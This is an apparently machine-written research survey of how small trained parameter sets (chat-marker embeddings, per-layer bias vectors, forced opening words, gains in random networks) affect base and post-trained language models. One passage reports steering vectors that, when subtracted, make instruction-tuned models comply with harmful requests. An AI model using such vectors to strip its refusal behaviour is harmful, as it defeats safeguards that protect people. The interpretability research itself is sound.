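Yamaguchi and colleagues tested how much the embedding and unembedding rows of existing chat markers matter. They continued pretraining Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on unlabeled text in one of seven languages. This improved the models' command of the language but made them worse at following instructions. To repair this, they averaged the weights with those of the original chat model and then copied the original rows for the special tokens back into both matrices.

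The table shows Llama's mean results over the seven languages. GSM8K and IFEval are in English, MGSM has math problems in Bengali and Telugu, and MT-Bench is a set of conversations graded by a judge model.

| Version | IFEval | GSM8K | MGSM | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Averaged weights and copied rows | 0.47 | 0.58 | 0.46 | 2.92 |
| Averaged weights only | 0.39 | 0.37 | 0.32 | 2.65 |

Copying the chat markers' input embedding and unembedding rows raised the GSM8K score by 21 points without any training. The unlabeled text contained no chat markers, so their input embeddings received no error signal and should hardly have moved. Their unembedding rows did receive one, because at every position training lowers the scores of all tokens except the correct one. The model would therefore become less likely to write the marker that ends its turn. Consistent with this, the repaired models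 stopped at about the same length as the original chat model in English translation. If this explanation is right, most of the benefit comes from the unembedding rows, but Yamaguchi and colleagues did not test the two sets of rows separately.

Formatting also matters when developers post-train all of a model's parameters. Poolside, a company that builds coding models, found that data and formatting choices were critical for stable post-training (*Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report*, 2026).

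### Stand-ins for a chat-marker experiment

Nobody appears to have published a study that trains only the chat markers' embeddings in a base model and measures how well the model then follows instructions. The soft-prompt results can answer parts of this question.

Xu and colleagues come closest, because they trained only input embeddings in two base models and tested the models on IFEval. Training the prefixes raised the scores by five to six points, more than full training did. But in the larger model, the starting text produced over half of that rise before any training, and the reward covered only math. An IFEval score near 33% is also low for an assistant, since Yamaguchi and colleagues measured 47% for a Llama model that had lost part of its chat ability.

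Zhang and colleagues' instruction-following prompt recovered 97% of a large gain, but the frozen student model had already learned to answer in a chat format. The prompt can therefore substitute for the later, reinforcement-learning part of post-training, but not for the step from base model to assistant. Most chat formats have only a few distinct markers, so the runs with shorter prompts suggest how much of a gain the markers' embeddings might recover. Prompts of two and eight vectors recovered 51% and 74% of the gain on math.

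A direct test would take little new work, because the LessWrong experiment with bias vectors already provides a base model, a set of conversations and 25 scripted tasks, and the same setup could train the markers' rows instead. Training the rows for reading and the rows for writing separately would also show whether a trained marker can end the reply at the right place, which the bias vectors did poorly.

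## What the trained vectors do inside the model

*Small Vectors, Big Effects* (Sinii and colleagues, 2025, revised February 2026) examines which words trained bias vectors make more likely and which parts of the frozen network respond to them.

When training adds a vector to every layer at once, the vectors adapt to one another, making it hard to tell how much each layer contributed to a gain. Sinii and colleagues therefore trained one vector at one layer, froze everything else, and repeated this for each layer of two models. The first was Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a base model that Alibaba had trained further on mathematical text. The second was Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which Meta had already post-trained, although the paper calls both base models. Training rewarded correct final answers to DeepScaleR problems.

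### One vector at one layer

The table gives average accuracy on six math benchmarks. "Greedy" means the model always takes the most likely token instead of sampling. The layer numbers start at 0.

| Version | Qwen, sampled | Qwen, greedy | Llama, sampled | Llama, greedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No vector | 14.3 | 24.8 | 11.7 | 21.5 |
| Last layer only | 29.4 | 38.7 | 14.7 | 21.6 |
| Next-to-last layer only | 36.9 | 39.6 | 20.1 | 23.1 |
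| Best single layer | 40.1 (layer 16) | 43.9 (layer 15) | 24.7 (layer 9) | 26.6 (layer 10) |
| All layers | 42.9 | 42.6 | 25.8 | – |
| Full fine-tuning | 43.8 | 46.0 | 26.4 | 28.4 |

The last column has no all-layer score because the paper prints the same figures for it as for sampling, including the error ranges, which is probably a copying mistake.

In Qwen, a vector trained at a single layer scored between 35% and 40% under sampling for 25 of the 28 layers, recovering 71% to 87% of the gain from full fine-tuning. The exceptions were the last layer and layers 23 and 24, where a normalization step weakened the vector. No single-layer vector matched the all-layer vectors under sampling, but four did under greedy decoding. Sinii and colleagues infer that training one vector finds the right mechanism but doesn't concentrate the model's predictions enough, so sampling still picks many poor tokens.

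The scores before training support this. Switching from sampling to greedy decoding adds 10.5 points in Qwen and 9.8 in Llama. Those 9.8 points are two-thirds of what full fine-tuning adds to Llama's sampled score, so much of Llama's apparent improvement may come from more often choosing the tokens it already rated most likely. Normalization gains could produce this effect directly, because increasing every gain before the unembedding by the same factor sharpens all the predictions.

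The single-layer scores that Sinii and colleagues report are lower bounds on what a constant vector can do at each layer, since training may miss a better vector, though their paper calls them upper bounds. Vakada and colleagues offer one reason why training might miss a better vector. If g is the gradient of the reward with respect to one layer's bias, and the reward varies smoothly, a small enough training step of size η raises the reward by at least η‖g‖²/2. In their experiment, ‖g‖² varied by orders of magnitude between layers, and training stopped after 200 steps, so some layers may have scored poorly because they learned slowly.

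### How a shift travels through the layers

Since many layers work about equally well, an early vector might turn into the later layers' vectors as it passes through the network. To test this, Sinii and colleagues ran the model with and without a vector at layer i and recorded the difference in the residual stream at each later layer, token by token. They computed two cosine similarities. The first compares each token's difference with the average difference, to measure whether the shift still points the same way for every token. The second compares each token's difference with the vector trained at that later layer.

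In Qwen, the shift was nearly uniform one layer later (a similarity of at least 0.8) but became less so with depth. For the layer 0 vector, the similarity fell to about 0.3, then recovered to 0.57 at the end of the network. The shift also didn't turn into the vectors trained at later layers. The shift from the layer 14 vector had a similarity of 0.53 with the vector trained at layer 15 and 0.11 with the one trained at layer 20. Two random directions in a stream of 3,584 dimensions typically have a similarity of about 0.02, so a little overlap remains. Llama showed the same pattern.

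These figures are relevant to re-gating. A vector added at the last layer is the same for every token. One added at layer 0 becomes a shift that differs considerably between tokens by the end, because the frozen layers in between respond to it differently depending on the text. Rescaling describes this poorly, because a constant vector adds a fixed amount of a feature whether or not the feature is present, instead of multiplying the existing amount.

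Sinii and colleagues conclude that vectors at different layers use different learned mechanisms. As further support, they trained two more vectors at layers 14 and 15, constrained to be orthogonal to the original and to each other. Accuracy fell with each additional vector, so the direction matters. But low similarity between two vectors is weak evidence that their mechanisms differ, because the two dissimilar vectors that Vakada and colleagues compared still fixed mostly the same errors.

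The average shifts at the end of the network also suggest that the vectors have more in common than the conclusion implies. In Qwen, the shifts produced by vectors at layers 0 to 26 all had similarities of at least 0.75 with one another. The shift from the last-layer vector had a similarity of only around 0.21 to the others.

### The last layer and the word "To"

Nothing follows the last layer except the final normalization and the unembedding, so a vector there can only raise or lower the scores of particular tokens. In Qwen, the vector was most similar to the unembedding row for "To" (cosine similarity 0.37). Sinii and colleagues had earlier interpreted vectors by their nearest words without checking whether those words caused the gain, but this time they checked.

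Across all tokens and positions in 1,000 prompts, the vector most increased the probability of "To", mainly at the first token of the reply. The vector is present at all positions, but the softmax makes its effect depend on how probable a token already is. Adding a constant c to one token's score multiplies its odds by eᶜ. With c = 2, a token with a probability of 20% rises to 65%, while one at 0.1% rises only to 0.7%. "To" is a plausible way to begin a solution but rarely a plausible next word in the middle of one, so its probability rises most at the start.

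They then removed the vector and appended "To" to each prompt, so that the untrained model had to continue from that word. Accuracy rose by 10 to 11 points with both sampling and greedy decoding, about 75% of the gain from the last-layer vector. This increase is roughly a third of the gain from full fine-tuning under sampling and half under greedy decoding.

This changes the reply's opening word without strengthening any feature inside the network or moving any threshold while the model writes its first token. The rest of the reply also changes, because every later token can attend to "To", and a reply that begins this way probably continues as a worked solution more often.

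In Llama, the last-layer vector recovered only 20% of the gain under sampling and almost nothing under greedy decoding. It was not strongly aligned with any token. The nearest were "final" and "Step", with similarities of 0.12 and 0.11. Its largest effect was again at the first position, where it made "Step" more likely. Appending "Step" to the prompt improved the model under both kinds of decoding, and did better than the vector under greedy decoding. Sinii and colleagues suggest that the vector, which is still applied after the first token, disturbs the later steps. Both results held when they trained the vectors on a different dataset, open-s1, with "To" for Qwen and "Step" for Llama.

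### Opening words in other base models

Later work found larger effects than the "To" result in newer base models. Wang, Dravid and colleagues (2026), in *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data*, listed 20 likely two-token openings for each model and kept the one whose sampled answers agreed with each other most, without using an answer key. For Olmo-3-7B, from the Allen Institute for AI, this was a period with two line breaks, followed by "Okay". Forcing every reply to start this way raised accuracy on MATH-500 from 42% to 78%, compared with 75% for a version trained with reinforcement learning. For Qwen3-14B, the opening "Alright," raised accuracy from 72% to 87%, about the level of its reinforcement-learned version, but made no difference on a coding test.

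When Wang and colleagues inserted "Okay" at the first or second paragraph of Olmo's reply, accuracy rose from 38% to between 69% and 71%. Inserting it at the third to sixth paragraph lowered accuracy to between 23% and 30%. This fits the explanation for Llama, where a vector that promotes "Step" throughout the reply did worse than placing the word once at the start.

Wang and colleagues also found out why such an uninformative word works. In one stage of Olmo's pretraining, "Okay" opened 83% of the synthetic reasoning examples. They replaced "okay" with "chicken" throughout that data and retrained the model from the same earlier checkpoint on 10 billion tokens. Starting replies with "Chicken" then gave a score of 37.2% on MATH-500, compared with 2.4% for a model trained on the unedited data. So the opening word selects a way of writing that the model learned from particular documents. This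 supports the view that post-training draws on existing abilities, but it also shows that developers may have added those abilities shortly before, by including worked reasoning in the pretraining data.

Forcing an opening word doesn't always recover most of the gain from reinforcement learning. In *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026), making a base model begin with "Alright" left a substantial gap to the reinforcement-learned model on 120 problems. The researchers then let the base model write but substituted the trained model's token at certain later points where the two disagreed. This added 5.2 points to the score, 56% of the total gain. Using the base model's own most likely token at such points scored 3.7 points lower, so the benefit came mainly from the trained model's choices and not just from committing to a token.

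*On Predictability of Reinforcement Learning Dynamics for Large Language Models* (2025) reports a related test in which a base model came close to the fully trained model's performance by continuing from the first 20 tokens of a trained model's solution. The single-word result with "To" is cleaner evidence about the base model, because 20 tokens are about one sentence, which can already contain a plan for the specific problem.

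### The next-to-last layer

A vector at the next-to-last layer scored higher than one at the last layer in both models, and its signal passes through just one more block. That makes it possible to find out which part of the block uses it. Sinii and colleagues took the trained vector and added it to the stream at the block's start (X), after attention (Y) or after the MLP (Z):

| Where the vector enters | Parts that can react | Qwen | Llama |
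|---|---|---|---|
| X, as in training | Attention, MLP, output layer | 36.9% | 20.1% |
| Y, skipping attention | MLP, output layer | Keeps over half of the gain | Keeps about 70% of the gain |
| Z, skipping the whole block | Output layer | Similar to the last-layer vector | Similar to the last-layer vector |

They also fed the vector to one query, key or value matrix of one attention head at a time. In Qwen, only one of these matrices, a value matrix, made much difference. Feeding the vector to it alone closed the whole remaining gap between skipping attention and the full result. If we ignore the normalization before attention, the head just passes on a transformed copy of the vector, as the algebra of attention predicts, and the attention pattern plays no part in the gain.

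A new vector trained directly at Y, where it cannot affect attention in the last block, reached 38.8%, slightly above the original vector's 36.9%. This shows that attention in the last block is unnecessary, and the patching shows that the original vector made little use of it.

Sinii and colleagues attribute the effect almost entirely to the MLP, but their results suggest that the output layer plays a larger role than that. If the vector at Z scored about as well as the last-layer vector (29.4%), the direct route to the output would account for about 15 of the 22.6 points that the next-to-last vector gained in Qwen, and the MLP would add the smaller part. In Llama, the same calculation gives the direct route only about 3 of 8.4 points, which leaves a larger share for the MLP and attention.

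The effect is a mixture. The direct part is again a preference for certain words, including "To" at the start. The part that runs through the MLP re-gates neurons by moving their thresholds. Sinii and colleagues did not identify which neurons switched on, so they can't rule out that some produced a combination of signals that the base model never computed.

They looked at which words changed in Qwen's replies. The vector favored words about procedure ("calculations" in place of "solution"), which may keep the model from ending its reply too early. It also favored line breaks and the symbols that begin a comment in Python. These selected examples illustrate the effect but don't measure it.

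The attention tests were less conclusive in Llama. Skipping attention lost part of the gain, but no single head accounted for that loss, so several heads may contribute together. Yet a vector trained directly at Y scored 19.9%, practically the same as the original's 20.1%.

### Middle layers and joint training

The patching covers only the last block, but the vectors that work best are in the middle of the network. Cheng, Wiegreffe and Manocha (2026) point out this limitation in *What Drives Representation Steering?* and examine middle-layer vectors in three instruction-tuned models of 2 to 8 billion parameters. Adding their vectors makes a model refuse harmless requests, and subtracting them makes it comply with harmful ones.

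Researchers ran each steered model with its attention scores fixed at the values from an unsteered run, so the vector could not change which tokens attend to which. This reduced the vector's effect by only 8.83% on average. They also traced the signal through the network and found that the strongest connections led into the value matrices, the MLPs and the output layer, with almost none into queries or keys. A constant vector can alter attention patterns in models with rotary position embeddings, but the vectors that researchers have examined hardly do so, unlike soft prompts, which work only through attention.

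Cheng and colleagues also compared a computed vector with two trained ones at the same layer. The cosine similarities between the vectors were only 0.10 to 0.42, but the parts of the network that carried their effects overlapped by about 90%, and the parts found for one vector also reproduced the effects of the others. Like the overlapping error corrections in math, this suggests that vectors with different directions don't necessarily work through different mechanisms. However, these models had already learned to refuse in post-training, so the same may not hold for a vector that makes a base model reason.

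None of these tests examines how vectors trained together work inside the model. In Qwen, most single vectors gained more than 20 points, while all 28 together gained 28.6, so the single-layer gains overlap heavily and we can't add them up to explain the joint result. If an earlier vector already promotes "To" in joint training, the last-layer vector may not learn to do the same and could learn something else. The study also covers only math problems with one checkable answer. A good opening may matter less for traits an assistant must maintain throughout a long conversation, such as a consistent tone. Nobody has analyzed the vectors that made a base model act as an assistant in the LessWrong experiment.

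### Moving vectors between related models

The final experiment in *Small Vectors, Big Effects* did use all-layer vectors. Sinii and colleagues trained them on one model and inserted them unchanged into a related model with the same width and depth. The table gives average accuracy and, in brackets, the gain from the transferred vectors as a share of the gain the receiving model gets from its own vectors.

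| Receiving model | No vectors | Base model's vectors | Instruct model's vectors | Math model's vectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.5 | 22.7 (own) | 9.0 (38%) | 7.6 (32%) |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct | 13.4 | 23.2 (94%) | 23.8 (own) | 16.6 (31%) |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 11.3 | 19.5 (36%) | 16.1 (21%) | 34.1 (own) |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 12.0 | 36.4 (own) | 20.8 (36%) | 30.0 (74%) |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 35.8 | 37.5 (55%) | 38.9 (own) | 34.8 (−34%) |
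| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 14.3 | 23.4 (32%) | 15.8 (5%) | 42.8 (own) |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.9 | 9.2 (own) | 3.2 (28%) | – |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 3.3 | 17.0 (74%) | 21.8 (own) | – |

Vectors trained on a base model work well in its instruction-tuned version, where they provide 55% to 94% of the gain. Instruction tuning therefore seems to leave the directions that help with math largely in place, as we would expect if it mostly adjusts existing features. Vectors moved from the instruction-tuned model to the base model work much less well, providing 28% to 38%. Transfer to and from the math models is also weak, except for Qwen2.5-7B. Sinii and colleagues conclude that the directions are largely preserved, which fits the base-to-instruction-tuned results better than the others.

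The negative cell reflects a small drop. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct already scored 35.8% without vectors, and its own vectors added 3.1 points. The math model's vectors lowered its score by about one point, which is −34% of that 3.1-point gain.

A more serious caveat is that the transfer in Llama disappeared when the prompt format changed. In the table, the Instruct model received its problems in the same format as the base model, a plain-text conversation between "User" and "Assistant", because the base model has no trained chat markers. When Sinii and colleagues instead used the chat format with markers from their main experiments, the Instruct model scored 11.8% without vectors, 26.1% with its own and 11.7% with the base model's. The Instruct model's vectors likewise had almost no effect on the base model (0.95% against 0.91%). So at least in Llama, part of what the vectors learn seems to depend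 on how the prompt leads into the reply.

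## Controls: the same parameters trained in random networks

The experiments described so far all started from pretrained networks, so they can't show how much of the result depends on pretraining. Researchers have also trained only the gains, biases or embeddings of networks whose other weights stayed at their random initial values. Anything such a network can do after training comes from a small set of trained parameters working with random weights.

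### The inference, premise by premise

The argument from a small parameter set to a latent ability has two premises and a conclusion:

1. A set of parameters this small cannot store a new ability.
2. Training it, with everything else frozen, produces the ability.
3. So the frozen network already had the ability.

Sinii and colleagues reason this way about math. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *On Potentiality and Actuality of Foundation Models*, extend the conclusion to adaptation in general. They trained one constant vector per layer on 17 knowledge and reasoning tasks in 18 language models. Average accuracy was 74.6%, compared with 62.0% before training, 74.5% with LoRA and 71.8% with full fine-tuning. They conclude that a foundation model already has the expertise for each task and needs only a constant shift to use it.

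The first premise could mean that there are too few tuned parameters to store an ability, or that they can't build anything new because a gain only scales and a bias only shifts. The second reading is false, at least for networks that are wide enough.

### Copying a network with gains and biases

Giannou, Rajput and Papailiopoulos (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Tuning Only the Normalization Layers*, proved that the right gains and biases can turn a random network into an exact copy of another network. Their networks have no attention. Each layer multiplies its input by a weight matrix, applies a gain and a bias to each result, and replaces negative numbers with zero (the ReLU function). Because the gains and biases come after the matrix, every neuron has its own gain and bias.

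Suppose the target layer multiplies an input x of d numbers by a matrix W*. The copy uses two random matrices: W₁, which expands the d numbers to d², and W₂, which reduces them to d again. The construction has three steps:

1. Set the first layer's biases so high that every sum is positive for any input in a bounded range. The ReLU then changes nothing.
2. Set the second layer's biases to cancel the constant that the first biases added.
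3. What remains is W₂ Γ W₁ x, where Γ is the diagonal matrix of the first layer's gains. Solve W₂ Γ W₁ = W* for the gains.

The last step is to solve a system of d² equations in d² unknown gains. Giannou and colleagues prove that, with random weights, this system has exactly one solution with probability 1.

With d = 1, we can do this by hand. Let the random weights be 0.5 and −0.8, and let the target be 3x for x between −1 and 1. The gain must be 3 / (0.5 × −0.8) = −7.5, so the first layer computes −3.75x. Adding a bias of 4 gives 4 − 3.75x, which is positive for every x in this range. Multiplying by the second weight gives 3x − 3.2, and a second bias of 3.2 leaves 3x.

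The random copy needs twice the depth of the target and a width of d² in every other layer. At the width of Llama-3.1-8B's residual stream (4,096), reproducing one matrix of 16.8 million weights takes 16.8 million neurons and about 137 billion random weights. A second theorem shows that the width can stay at d if the network has skip connections, but each target layer then takes d + 1 random layers, and the total number of weights still grows as d³. Setting most of the random weights to zero lowers the total to roughly √d times the size of the target.

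The theorem shows that scaling and shifting can produce functions that no neuron in the frozen network computed. So when training changes only gains, we can't infer that it only rescaled existing features. The theorem doesn't show that a few parameters can encode a large ability, because the copy trains as many gains per layer as the target has weights.

Giannou and colleagues point out that their proof doesn't involve training, so gradient descent may not find the gains it constructs, and that it doesn't cover transformers. The proof also treats the normalization statistics as constants, whereas LayerNorm and RMSNorm recompute them for every token. Llama has only 4,096 gains per normalization layer, far fewer than the construction needs.

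### Biases as switches

Williams, Ryoo and colleagues proved in *Expressivity of Neural Networks with Random Weights and Learned Biases* (2024) that a wide enough network with one hidden layer and random weights can approximate any continuous function on a bounded region when only its biases are adjusted.

The proof starts from a small network that approximates the function; classical theorems guarantee that one exists. Williams and colleagues then draw so many random neurons that some have nearly the same weights as each neuron in the small network. They give those neurons the corresponding biases from the small network, and all the others biases so negative that they never switch on.

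Random neurons rarely have the right weights by chance, so the network has to be enormously wide. If a neuron has 10 weights and each must land in a window covering a tenth of its range, one random neuron in ten billion has suitable weights. Williams and colleagues say their proof overestimates the necessary width by orders of magnitude.

In practice, much smaller networks worked. A single layer of 32,000 random neurons learned seven sets of small images, showing clothing or handwritten characters, with only its 32,000 biases retrained for each set. The results were similar to training all of the roughly 25 million parameters, except on one set of Japanese characters. In a recurrent network, which feeds its output back into itself, bias training failed to reproduce an oscillating signal when the frozen random weights were too small, while full training succeeded.

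The construction in the proof only re-gates the network, meaning that it selects which existing neurons are active. Those neurons have random weights, and no earlier training gave the network the function. So even if we could prove that post-training only moves thresholds, that wouldn't show that the base model had learned the resulting ability.

### BatchNorm in random image networks

Frankle, Schwab and Morcos (2020) ran the best-known experiment of this type in *Training BatchNorm and Only BatchNorm*. BatchNorm is similar to LayerNorm, but it standardizes each feature over a batch of examples and then applies one gain and one bias per feature. They trained only these gains and biases in ResNets, a common type of image network, and left all other parameters at their random initial values, including the output layer.

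On CIFAR-10, a ResNet with 110 layers reached 93.3% accuracy when every weight was trainable and 69.5% when only its 8,300 gains and biases were, with the rest left random. Guessing among the ten classes gives 10%, so training the gains and biases recovered 71% of the improvement that full training gave over guessing. Per-layer vectors recovered 68% for Llama-3.1-8B on six math benchmarks. The tasks are too different for a real comparison, but a network evidently doesn't need any relevant ability beforehand to recover about 70%.

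Accuracy rose with the number of random features available. It was 48% with 14 layers and 82% with 866. Making the 14-layer network 32 times wider raised its accuracy to 73%. On ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes, the correct class was among the network's top five predictions 17% of the time with 50 layers and 32% with 200.

Training two randomly chosen weights per feature in place of the gain and the bias reached only 56% accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 4% on ImageNet. Matching the gains and biases on CIFAR-10 took 8 to 16 randomly chosen weights per feature, so accuracy depends on which parameters are trained as well as how many.

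Selection again explains part of the result. Between a quarter and a third of the gains ended up within 0.01 of zero, and setting them to exactly zero didn't change the accuracy, so the network had effectively discarded those features. Small ResNets with the same number of parameters, all of them trainable, did better by up to 5 to 10 points, so the same number of trained parameters gives higher accuracy when they learn features than when they select among random ones.

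### Transformers with only their embeddings trained

The closest control for language models is *Algorithmic Capabilities of Random Transformers*, in which Zhong and Andreas (2024) trained only the input embeddings, position embeddings and unembedding matrix of two-layer transformers. They used four tasks:

- modular addition, which asks for the remainder of a sum after division by 199
- needle-in-a-haystack, where the model must find the value that followed a given marker earlier in the text
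- addition of two ten-digit numbers
- deciding whether a string of up to 60 parentheses is balanced

The table gives median test accuracy over ten random starts. The last column gives the number of parameters trained in the wide random model, whose frozen layers hold another 25.2 million.

| Task | Random, width 1,024 | Random, width 16 | Fully trained, width 16 | Numbers trained at width 1,024 |
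|---|---|---|---|---|
| Modular addition | 100% | 1.3% | 97.2% | 203,776 |
| Needle-in-a-haystack | 100% | 7.5% | 12.0% | 626,688 |
| Ten-digit addition | 100% | 26.6% | 67.5% | 104,448 |
| Balanced parentheses | 100% | 87.3% | 100% | 90,112 |

The ten-digit addition result is a problem for the first premise. The model learned the task with fewer trained numbers than the 131,072 needed to add one bias vector per layer to Llama-3.1-8B. Training only the input and position embeddings, which hold 72,704 numbers, was enough. Memorization can't explain the result, because training used about ten million of some 10²⁰ possible problems, so practically every test problem was new.

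Zhong and Andreas explain this with what they call subspace selection. In a wide random network, the layers happen to compute something useful in a few of the many directions, and training finds embeddings that keep the activations in those directions. In modular addition, ten directions accounted for 73% of the variation in the random model's trained embeddings, compared with 42% in the fully trained model.

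The method works poorly when a task needs many directions at once. Zhong and Andreas trained a random transformer of width 512 to imitate small target transformers, and its error rose sharply as the target's width grew from 12 to 32. They also trained on TinyStories, a set of simple children's stories. A random transformer of width 512, with about 10 million trained parameters, reached a loss of 2.64, while full training reached 1.35. These losses are equivalent to guessing each next token from about 14 and 4 equally likely options, respectively. The random transformer's stories were mostly grammatical and mostly nonsense. A fully trained model of width 32, with 0.7 million parameters, did about as well as the random one.

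These experiments trained the embeddings of the whole vocabulary, so they don't show what training the embeddings of only a few new tokens could achieve in a random transformer.

### How much the numbers can store

The first premise is harder to refute if it is read as a claim about storage. Llama's added bias vectors contain 131,072 numbers. At 16 bits each, they hold 2,097,152 bits, or 256 kilobytes, which is about the size of a short novel in plain text.

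Training probably can't use all of this space. Zhong and Andreas had transformers memorize random associations worth 9 bits each. Training all the parameters stored 2.88 bits per parameter, and training only the embeddings of a random model stored 0.41. Llama's vectors would hold about 46 kilobytes at the first rate and under 7 at the second. These estimates are rough because the rates come from two-layer models and other types of parameters.

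A few kilobytes are more than enough to store a new procedure. A program that adds long numbers fits in a few hundred bytes, and a secret reordering of the alphabet takes log₂(26!), or about 88 bits. Gröger and colleagues tested this in pretrained models with two tasks, a cipher on the first letter of the input and a lookup table of words. Both used arbitrary keys that could not have appeared in pretraining text. Training constant vectors matched LoRA on both tasks, so a small set of parameters can store a new rule when the frozen model provides the means to apply it.

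Reasoning about word problems also takes vocabulary, grammar and facts, which are much less likely to all fit in these parameters. The first premise is therefore plausible for general competence in a language, but doubtful for a procedure, a style or a rule about when to stop.

Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, trained far fewer parameters. Their method, TinyLoRA, changes each weight matrix only along directions already prominent in it, mixes those directions with fixed random matrices, and trains only the mixing coefficients. With reinforcement learning, 13 coefficients raised Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct from 76% to 91% on GSM8K, and 120 raised it to 95%. Thirteen 16-bit numbers hold 208 bits, which is certainly too few to encode how to do arithmetic in English.

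Supervised training on example solutions reached only 83% with 13 coefficients and 84% with 120. Morris and colleagues suggest that supervised training has to absorb every detail of the examples, whereas a right-or-wrong reward carries at most one bit per sampled answer. Their GSM8K runs used 7,500 problems, four samples each and three passes, so the reward carried at most 90,000 bits, or 11 kilobytes, which is less than even a modest set of vectors can store.

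The 13-coefficient result has a weakness in its second premise, that training produced the ability. The paper's table of harder benchmarks lists 88.2% on GSM8K for the same untrained model, a figure from another group's evaluation. Compared with that baseline, 91% is a small improvement. Much of the 15-point gain may come from prompts and answer formats, which need few bits.

The other benchmarks in that table are more informative. Over all six, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct averaged 40.3% untrained, 50.1% with 13 coefficients, 54.6% with 100,352 and 55.2% after full fine-tuning, so 13 coefficients recovered 66% of the gain from full fine-tuning. The math version of the model needed more coefficients, recovering 29% of its gain with 196 and 80% with 100,352.

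### What pretraining contributes

A good reply to the random-network results is that random networks need far more width or depth than trained ones and usually still fall short. The random transformer failed at modular addition at width 16, and even with 866 layers the random ResNet trailed a fully trained one with 110. Pretrained language models, by contrast, come close to full fine-tuning at their existing width, whether the tuned parameters are vectors or, in models already instruction-tuned, soft prompts.

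The results for randomly chosen parameters also differ. In BERT, they recovered most of the improvement, but in random ResNets they did much worse than gains and biases. This may be because a pretrained network has so many useful features that almost any small adjustment can bring some of them out, whereas finding them in a random network takes a careful search. The architectures and tasks differ too, so this comparison is only suggestive.

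Pretraining supplies most of what these methods need, but two accounts of what it supplies fit the evidence equally well. Pretraining may have built the whole ability, which the tuned vectors only switch on. Or it may have built good parts, such as features for quantities and for the steps of an argument, which the vectors connect in a way the base model never did. Random networks need enormous width because their parts are useful only by chance. With good parts, tuning a few constants could be enough at normal width under either account.

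### Three senses of "already there"

Part of the disagreement is about what it means for an ability to be "already there". The phrase has at least three senses, and two of them apply to random networks.

| Sense | What must hold for the base model | How to check | Random networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature present | A direction in its activations tracks the relevant property | Fit a linear classifier to the activations | Often, if they are wide |
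| Circuit present | Some path through its weights computes the answer, given suitable internal inputs | Find the path and activate it | Yes, for ten-digit addition at width 1,024 |
| Behavior reachable by prompting | Ordinary text gets the model to perform the task | Search over prompts and opening words | Almost certainly not |

Zhong and Andreas use the circuit sense when they conclude that some abilities exist in transformers before training. This use is legitimate, but it makes "already there" a weak claim, because the claim then holds for a network that has never seen any data.

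The prompting sense is the strictest, and it is the one that matters for what a user could get a base model to do. Part of the gain in math meets it, because opening words such as "To" and "Okay" produce that part. The math prompt that Zhang and colleagues distilled does not meet it, because written instructions had almost none of its effect.

Gröger and colleagues propose a different test, which counts an ability as latent if a constant vector also works on inputs that never appeared in training, and as memorized if it works only on the training items. This rules out simple memorization, but it doesn't show that the ability was latent, because a newly learned rule can generalize too. For example, a cipher on first letters works on any new word whose first letter appeared in training, even though the key is entirely new. Random transformers can also add numbers that never appeared in training.

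### Controls that would make the inference sound

Some of the necessary controls exist, but no study of added bias vectors in a base model has run them all.

Training an equal number of randomly chosen parameters in the same pretrained model would show whether any small set of parameters works as well as the vectors. The BERT studies included this control, but Sinii and colleagues compared their vectors only with LoRA and full fine-tuning.

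Training the same vectors in an untrained copy of the model would show how much the architecture contributes. This control would have to use supervised examples, because an untrained model would never earn a reward for a correct answer. The vectors would probably fail on word problems. That would confirm that pretraining matters, but not whether it gives the model the ability to solve these problems or only useful components that the vectors learn to combine.

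Gröger and colleagues report a control in which the LoRA has random weights but the model around it is pretrained. The average direction of the trained LoRA's changes had a cosine similarity of 0.64 with the separately trained vectors, compared with 0.06 for the random LoRA, so training finds a specific direction. However, the control weakens their evidence that adaptation moves all inputs the same way. The change for each input had a similarity of 0.91 with the average change in the trained LoRA, but this was already 0.84 in the random LoRA, so most of the uniformity appears without training.

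Capacity could be tested by training the vectors on arbitrary tables of increasing size until they fail to learn them. That would replace the estimate of 7 to 256 kilobytes with a measurement for the specific model. If the vectors could store far less information than any plausible description of the ability would require, the first premise would hold for that case.

The most decisive control would change the pretraining data. Researchers could pretrain two copies of a model, one on text without worked solutions, and train the same vectors in both. If the vectors recovered a similar share of the gain in both copies, they would be assembling the skill from more general parts. If they failed only in the copy that saw no worked solutions, the other copy probably had the skill already. Wang and colleagues did something similar on a small scale with their "chicken" experiment. Removing a whole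 skill is harder because traces of it appear throughout ordinary text.

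## Comparing base models with their fully post-trained versions

The controls with random networks test what a few trained parameters can do, but they don't show what ordinary post-training does when it can change every weight. Post-training may work differently even where trained vectors score nearly as well. Several groups have therefore directly compared base models with their post-trained versions, looking at the weights, the activations, or the attention heads and neurons behind a particular behavior.

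### Scaling and rotating the weights

He and Cao (2026), in *Understanding Post-Training Structural Changes in Large Language Models*, compared the weight matrices of Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B with those of two models built from it. One is Alibaba's instruction-tuned version. The other is DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, which learned to imitate long solutions written by a reasoning model. They used the singular value decomposition, which writes any matrix as

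W = U Σ Vᵀ

The columns of V are perpendicular input directions, the columns of U are perpendicular output directions, and Σ is a diagonal matrix of numbers called singular values. For each i, multiplying by W takes the part of the input that lies along column i of V, scales it by the singular value σᵢ, and outputs the result along column i of U.

In both post-trained models, nearly all singular values in all layers had changed by about the same factor α. Only the smallest ones deviated, and in reasoning models the output matrices of attention had larger factors than the rest. Multiplying every singular value of a weight matrix W by α rescales it to αW. Tuning normalization gains could have the same effect on any matrix that directly follows a normalization layer, by multiplying every gain by α. Scaling both the query and key matrices by α multiplies attention scores by α², which makes attention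 more concentrated if α is above 1 and less concentrated if it is below 1. He and Cao link the scaling to temperature, the setting that controls how strongly a softmax favors the highest score.

The input and output directions changed too. He and Cao describe the change as a rotation Q₁ of the output directions and a rotation Q₂ of the input directions, and found the two nearly identical. Writing Q for both, the new matrix is

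W_post ≈ α U (Q Σ Qᵀ) Vᵀ

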